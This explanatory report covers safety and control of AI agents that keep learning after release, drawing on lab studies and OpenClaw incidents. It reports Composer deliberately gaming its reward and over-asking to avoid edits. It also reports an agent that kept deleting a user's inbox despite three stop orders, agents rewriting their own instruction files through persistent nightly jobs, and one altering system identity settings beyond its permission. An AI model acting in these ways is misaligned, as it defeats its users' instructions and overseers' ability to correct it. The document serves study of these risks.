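**Filtering experience** means deciding what may enter the agent's memory or training. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* recommends recording where each proposed update came from, which tasks it is for, which safety tests it passed and how to reverse it. A developer can then refuse an update of unknown origin or confine it to one task. It is best to filter early, before the agent learns other things that depend on a bad update.

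Filtering training data can also teach an agent behavior that its designer didn't intend. Cursor at first left invalid commands from its model Composer out of the training data, so Composer was never penalized for them. It learned to issue them deliberately when it was likely to fail.

A designer can **freeze** an agent without knowing what went wrong, but this gives up the benefits of further learning and works only on copies the designer can reach. **Rolling back** requires a version saved before the trouble started. If several agents share a memory, the designer must also find out where a bad entry has spread. Sheth and colleagues add that an open-ended system's history is hard to reconstruct afterwards, because it depended on feedback from surroundings that may no longer exist. The designer therefore needs to record this history as the agent learns.

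**Testing updates before release** requires time as well as access. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends that developers collect past failures, test every update against them, and release each update to a few users first. Because this slows improvement, the paper suggests stricter tests for agents with powerful tools than for assistants that only read. *RADE* (2026) proposes letting memory change quickly but updating weights less often and testing those updates more thoroughly. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) adds that whatever proposes an update should not be the only judge of it.

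The version a developer compares each update with also matters. Suppose a model refuses 99 percent of dangerous requests, and each update lowers that figure by 0.1 percentage points. The developer rejects any update that scores more than 0.5 points below the comparison version. If the developer always compares with the previous version, every update passes, and after 50 updates, or about ten days at Composer's fastest pace, the model refuses only 94 percent. The developer would reject the sixth update if each one were compared with the original version.

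Oxford AIGI proposes limits that would trigger new tests when a model has drifted too far from the version that testers examined. These limits would catch only changes that the developer measures. Oxford AIGI also suggests checking, after each batch of updates, whether the parts of the network that produce refusals are still intact, but interpretability researchers don't yet have mature methods for tracking them as a model learns.

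### Does a hosted agent stay within reach?

If the developer hosts the agent, all these means remain available. Every version has a number, the developer can record every session, and users lose access to a bad version as soon as the developer replaces it. Jackson and colleagues argue that models are less able to cheat undetected when they learn from real users. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but people who are trying to get work done will object. Jackson and colleagues regard each attempt to exploit the reward as a bug report.

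But users report only what bothers them. The imaginary coding assistant that refused less and less would please most of its users, and the few who wanted malware would not complain.

Models may also change faster than they can be assessed. METR's review of automated research was published nearly four months after the date it assessed. In that time, a model updated every five hours could have gone through more than 500 versions. The three researchers Patel interviewed expect the gap between releases to shrink from about three months to a week, then a day and eventually an hour. Developers could wait for slower tests, but Sheth and colleagues argue that improving any two of safety, speed and novelty makes the third worse. They give examples of this trade-off but don't prove it.

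Byrnes's objection is about an AI that can judge and build on its own ideas. A developer that hosts the AI could stop it, but would still have to recognise when to do so. Byrnes considers the reply that the AI could use its inventiveness only on the problem people give it, such as where to build a solar cell factory, and not on finding new ways to satisfy its own drives. He doesn't know how to ensure this. He doesn't expect it to turn out fine by default, but he doesn't think failure is certain either. Restricting the AI this way would be especially hard if it were also rewarded for curiosity.

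The two sides are partly talking about different systems. In an early 2026 interview with Liron, host of the podcast Doom Debates, Byrnes said he expects a new kind of AI that works more like a brain, and that today's language models get their abilities mainly by imitating people. Cursor's success in correcting Composer is therefore weak evidence against him, and his argument gives little reason to think Cursor can't control Composer. The view that hosting preserves control is convincing for present systems because their developers still freeze and test each version. It would be much less convincing if developers let the weights change continuously and tested only occasionally.

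Byrnes also describes an approach in which designers stop trying to control the outcome. They could give AIs social and moral drives that they approve of, and accept whatever the AIs come to want after learning and reflection, just as people are generally happy to leave the future to the next generation without knowing what it will want. This depends on the drives having the right content. Designers would not have the same reason to trust an agent with only a drive for novelty or learning progress.

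### Copies on other people's machines

A designer who gives an agent away loses most of these means. In October 2026, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters. According to *Edition 15* (Patience, 2026), it can run on two Mac Studio desktop computers. Anyone who downloads such a model and has enough computing power can keep training it, and can add a curiosity bonus. Meta can publish a better version, but it can't make anyone switch, and it has no record of what the copies learn. Its influence on the copies comes almost entirely from decisions it made before publication.

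Control can also pass to someone else. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5, and only Cursor, not Moonshot, can roll Composer back. Someone running a downloaded model at home has the same technical power over that copy, but may not test it for safety or have anyone else to notice a problem.

A learning robot in someone's home falls between these cases. Its maker may be able to send it updates, but the owner can disconnect it or refuse to let the maker record what happens in the house. Without a record, the maker can't tell what the robot has learned. Mistakes may also be permanent, since, as *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* warns, "software rollback cannot undo physical harm".

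The maker could limit the risk by freezing the robot's weights and skills before the sale and letting it learn only through notes that the owner can read and erase. The robot could then learn where the fruit bowl is, but would need a tested update to learn to open a new kind of lock.

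## What have agents that keep learning in use done so far?

Most of the evidence on agents that keep learning comes from laboratory studies of language-model agents, plus a few incidents with software that people run on their own computers. Nearly all these agents learned from finished tasks or people's reactions, not from curiosity, so the evidence is about learning after release in general and bears only indirectly on content-neutral drives.

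### Safety before and after learning

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured how safe agents were before and after they improved themselves by retraining their weights, storing memories, building tools, or changing their workflow (the steps they follow to handle a task). Apart from one test with hidden malicious code, nobody was trying to make the agents unsafe.

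To study learning that changes a model's weights, the researchers tested models that had learned from tasks they invented themselves, including the Absolute Zero models, which write and solve programming exercises. All of them gave fewer safe answers after this training, even when the exercises contained nothing harmful. The researchers also repeated the Absolute Zero training for 200 steps, testing every 10 steps, and saw safety decline gradually.

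This part of the study comes closest to a neutral drive, because Absolute Zero rewards a model for proposing exercises of the right difficulty, whatever they are about. But it also rewards correct answers, and that reward may have caused the decline. The model also learned in training rather than in use.

Another agent learned to operate a computer by practising the steps where it had recently failed. After training, it was less safe in most categories of risk, and it no longer refused harmful instructions or avoided phishing websites.

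The table shows results for agents whose weights never changed.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After an attempted fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent's notes | Refused harmful requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| A coding agent's notes | Carried out harmful requests | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| An assistant's memories of past cases | Gave unsafe responses | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
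| A workflow for writing code | Refused harmful requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| A workflow for writing code | Carried out harmful requests | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The coding agent's notes were strategies it had drawn from three rounds of ordinary software problems. It had no notes before those rounds, and afterwards it was given them with every harmful request. Some of the effect may therefore come from giving a model a lot of coding advice, whether or not the advice came from experience. The agent also refused almost everything at first, so it could hardly have become safer.

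The workflow had plenty of room to improve, but it became less safe after an automatic search adjusted it for 20 rounds to do better on harmless programming problems. The winning version, which looks innocent, wrote three answers independently and combined them. The combining step favoured detailed answers, and a more detailed answer to a harmful request can do more harm. In one case it chose a program that contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed messages saying it had.

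For the assistants, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each contained memories of past responses and how well they had gone, followed by a new request where repeating the successful response would be a mistake. When a user had been shot, one medical assistant offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. None of the models made such mistakes without the memories. But the researchers wrote the memories to mislead, so the 71.8 percent doesn't measure how often ordinary experience would mislead an agent.

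The results on tools are harder to interpret. Eight models each built tools for harmless tasks, such as unpacking an archive, and then reused them where security mattered, such as on an archive that might be booby-trapped. On average, the models handled 65.5 percent of the second tasks unsafely, but that figure includes ordinary careless programming, which would be dangerous even if the agents never kept their tools. In the test with hidden malicious code, the best model refused only 7.28 percent of the infected projects. Telling it to check for safety first raised the refusal rate to 69 percent.

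None of the fixes the researchers tried fully restored an agent's safety. They told agents that used notes and memories to treat past experience as a reference and decide for themselves. They also gave one Absolute Zero model extra safety training, which raised its share of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its original level.

### One generous refund

The decline was sometimes sudden. Shao and colleagues followed one customer-service agent through 100 simulated conversations, testing it on the same number of requests after every ten conversations. Its safety was stable until the sixtieth conversation and then fell sharply. The logs showed that it had recently received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and had concluded that refunds earn high ratings.

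This was a single run with only 10 test requests each time, so it is weak evidence of how often such collapses happen. But it suggests how copies of one agent could come to behave differently. If each conversation has a 1 percent chance of teaching this lesson, about 45 percent of the copies will have learned it after 60 conversations, even though all of them started the same and did the same job. A company that tested one copy could easily pick one that hadn't learned it.

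### Assistants that learn the wrong lesson from useful work

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that could learn with otherwise identical agents that couldn't. Both worked as personal assistants for a fictional person, with access to 89 files, including emails, calendars, health records and finances. The learning agent first did five ordinary tasks and received feedback on whether it had completed them. Depending on the test, it could respond by rewriting its instructions, its procedures for handling memory, or its tools. The researchers then turned learning off and gave both agents five more tasks, each possible to complete safely.

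In one example, feedback on an early task led the agent to adopt a rule that was useful for that task. It later applied the rule in a different situation and gave away access information that the recipient didn't need. The agent that couldn't learn kept the information private.

The researchers tested three recent models on 48 such sequences. Learning agents completed more of the later tasks in all but one combination of model and type of change. But every combination also produced safety failures that the researchers traced to something the agent had learned.

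Das and colleagues were looking for failures and rewrote each task up to five times to find them, so their results don't estimate how often learning goes wrong. They also started with safety tests that the non-learning agent had passed, so the learning agent could hardly do better. The study can therefore show that useful learning sometimes causes harm, but not whether it makes some agents safer.

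The agents' written reasoning also changed as they learned, and a monitor that read it could reduce unsafe behaviour with few false alarms. This is encouraging for developers who monitor an agent after release, as long as its reasoning remains informative.

Agents can also lose earlier abilities as they adapt. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) studies this problem and proposes a method for preserving those abilities. It warns that more stable agents could also be more persistent when people misuse them or when they behave in unintended ways.

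### What users and developers have noticed

Composer, a coding model that learns from users' reactions, often asked questions to avoid risky edits. Its developer, Cursor, wants it to ask when a request is ambiguous. But Composer was never penalised for code it didn't write, so the reward always favoured asking more and editing less. Jackson and colleagues write that its rate of editing would have fallen steeply if they had not noticed the trend and changed the reward.

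Cursor could see this trend because it collects data from all its users, whereas someone who runs an agent at home sees only their own experience. OpenClaw, an agent program that people run on their own computers, reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days of its launch. Much of its behaviour depends on text files that the agent can edit, including SOUL.md, which describes the agent's personality. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* explains that the program inserts this file into normal sessions, so one added sentence can affect a great deal of later behaviour.

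Sheth and colleagues report that an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own SOUL.md, and that nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. Their source is a guide to agent permissions from the vendor CrewClaw. No first-hand account seems to be public, so it is unclear what the instructions were, whether anyone removed them, and whether the agent had the idea by itself.

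CrewClaw's story is at least technically plausible. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* warns that scheduled jobs keep running after the conversation that created them ends. *Self-Improving Agent v3*, an OpenClaw add-on hosted in the ClawHub library, sets up a nightly job that rewrites the agent's files with new lessons. It also has the agent check for the job at the start of each session and recreate it if missing, so an owner who deleted only the job would soon have it back. ClawHub flags the add-on as suspicious. If the agent in CrewClaw's story had an add-on like this, a person had already decided that the agent should rewrite itself.

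CodeReclaimers' *Running OpenClaw*, a first-hand account, describes a milder surprise. An owner told an agent that it could name itself. The agent chose "Echo" and also changed the name and email address that the computer attaches to all programming work. The change was harmless and outlasted the conversation, but the agent made it because it interpreted a permission too broadly, not because it had learned something from experience.

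Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* describes an agent that kept a file of notes about its owner. The owner read the file and found an accurate description of how they make strategic decisions, which they had never told the agent. It had worked this out from watching them. Nobody had chosen this for the agent to learn, but the owner could find it easily because the notes were in plain text.

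An agent's behaviour can also change because its owner decides it should. According to a log on the website Seeking Gradient, instructions to act by default and ask permission less often were added to an agent's files on February 17, 2026. Someone who saw only the agent's behaviour might think it had become more independent on its own.

### The deleted inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, gave a first-hand account of the other OpenClaw incident that Sheth and colleagues cite. Yue asked an agent to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until told. It started deleting emails anyway. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and a screenshot in which Yue tells the agent three times within about two minutes to stop, while it carries on. Yue couldn't stop it by phone and had to run to the computer.

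Yue explained that the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the program shortens a long conversation to make room for more. The instruction to wait was lost in the process, so this was a loss of memory rather than a case of the agent learning from experience that it didn't need permission.

The cause isn't entirely certain. Another user suggested that the agent might have had instructions to be proactive. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had deleted every such instruction she could find, but thought she might have missed something.

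The arrangement had worked well on a small practice inbox, so the incident shows how a test can miss a problem that appears only at full size. It also shows that lasting memory can make an agent safer. 3DTested's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*, a second-hand account, reports that the agent afterwards edited its own long-term memory file, which survives compaction. If the instruction to wait had been in that file from the start, compaction would not have removed it.

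### Where are the curious robots?

There seems to be no published record of a robot that explored under an intrinsic drive for months in a home or outdoors. Baldassarre and colleagues' warning that curious robots might search bags in people's homes is a prediction. They also expect that a robot in a complex place might explore only a small part of it, or learn a little about many things but nothing well enough to be useful.

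The longest experiments with curiosity-driven robots took place mostly in simulation. The robot dog was real, but it could not leave its play mat. The robots learned some things their designers had not asked for, such as balancing cubes on their corners, but they had no opportunity to learn anything that would be alarming in a home.

People have more experience with software agents, but it is also recent. *Agents of Chaos* notes that little is known about how agents fail in practice when they run continuously, deal with real people and can modify themselves. The controlled studies don't fill this gap, because the agents in SEABench learned from only five tasks before their tests and the customer-service agent had only 100 conversations.

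### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have directly tested whether a neutral drive lets designers control what an agent learns. Such a test would give many copies of an agent the same drive, put them in different settings, and follow them for months. Bau Lab, a research group, runs several OpenClaw agents from the same starting files, and *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes the lab's dashboard for tracking how those files change. The dashboard would be useful for recording what each copy learns, but these agents work for people and don't run on a curiosity drive. Cursor is considering versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would show how one model changes among different users, but again with an extrinsic reward.

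Suppose researchers put 10 curious robots in kitchens, 10 in workshops and 10 in offices, with the rooms of each type furnished identically. After six months, they test how well each robot can open locks. They could then calculate how much of the variation in scores comes from the setting:

S = B / (B + W)

B is the variance of the three settings' average scores, and W is the average variance among robots in the same setting. If the averages are 20, 50 and 80 points, B is 600. If robots in the same setting typically differ from their average by 10 points, W is 100 and S is 0.86, so a designer who knew where a robot would live could predict its skill with locks quite well. If they typically differ by 30 points, W is 900 and S is 0.4, and the robot's skill would depend much more on chance.

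Ecoffet and colleagues propose copying a system and varying only its random seed. This would measure how much robots with the same drive differ from one another (W), but not how much difference the drive makes (B). To measure B, the researchers would also need robots with a different drive. They would also need robots that had stopped learning, to measure how much of the variation comes from the tests themselves.

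The researchers could test whether any robot had come to want to open locks, which a test of skill would not show, by giving each robot a lock it had fully mastered and something new to learn about. A robot that followed only its learning-progress drive should ignore the lock, so one that kept returning to it might have acquired a goal of its own, though it might also be returning out of habit.

Researchers would have to repeat the tests every month because S could change. If chance discoveries open up new things to learn, as when one robot opens a cupboard and another doesn't, robots in identical kitchens should become less alike and S should fall. If every robot eventually opens the same cupboards, S could rise again, and a designer could predict what the robots know after a year more accurately than what they know after a month.
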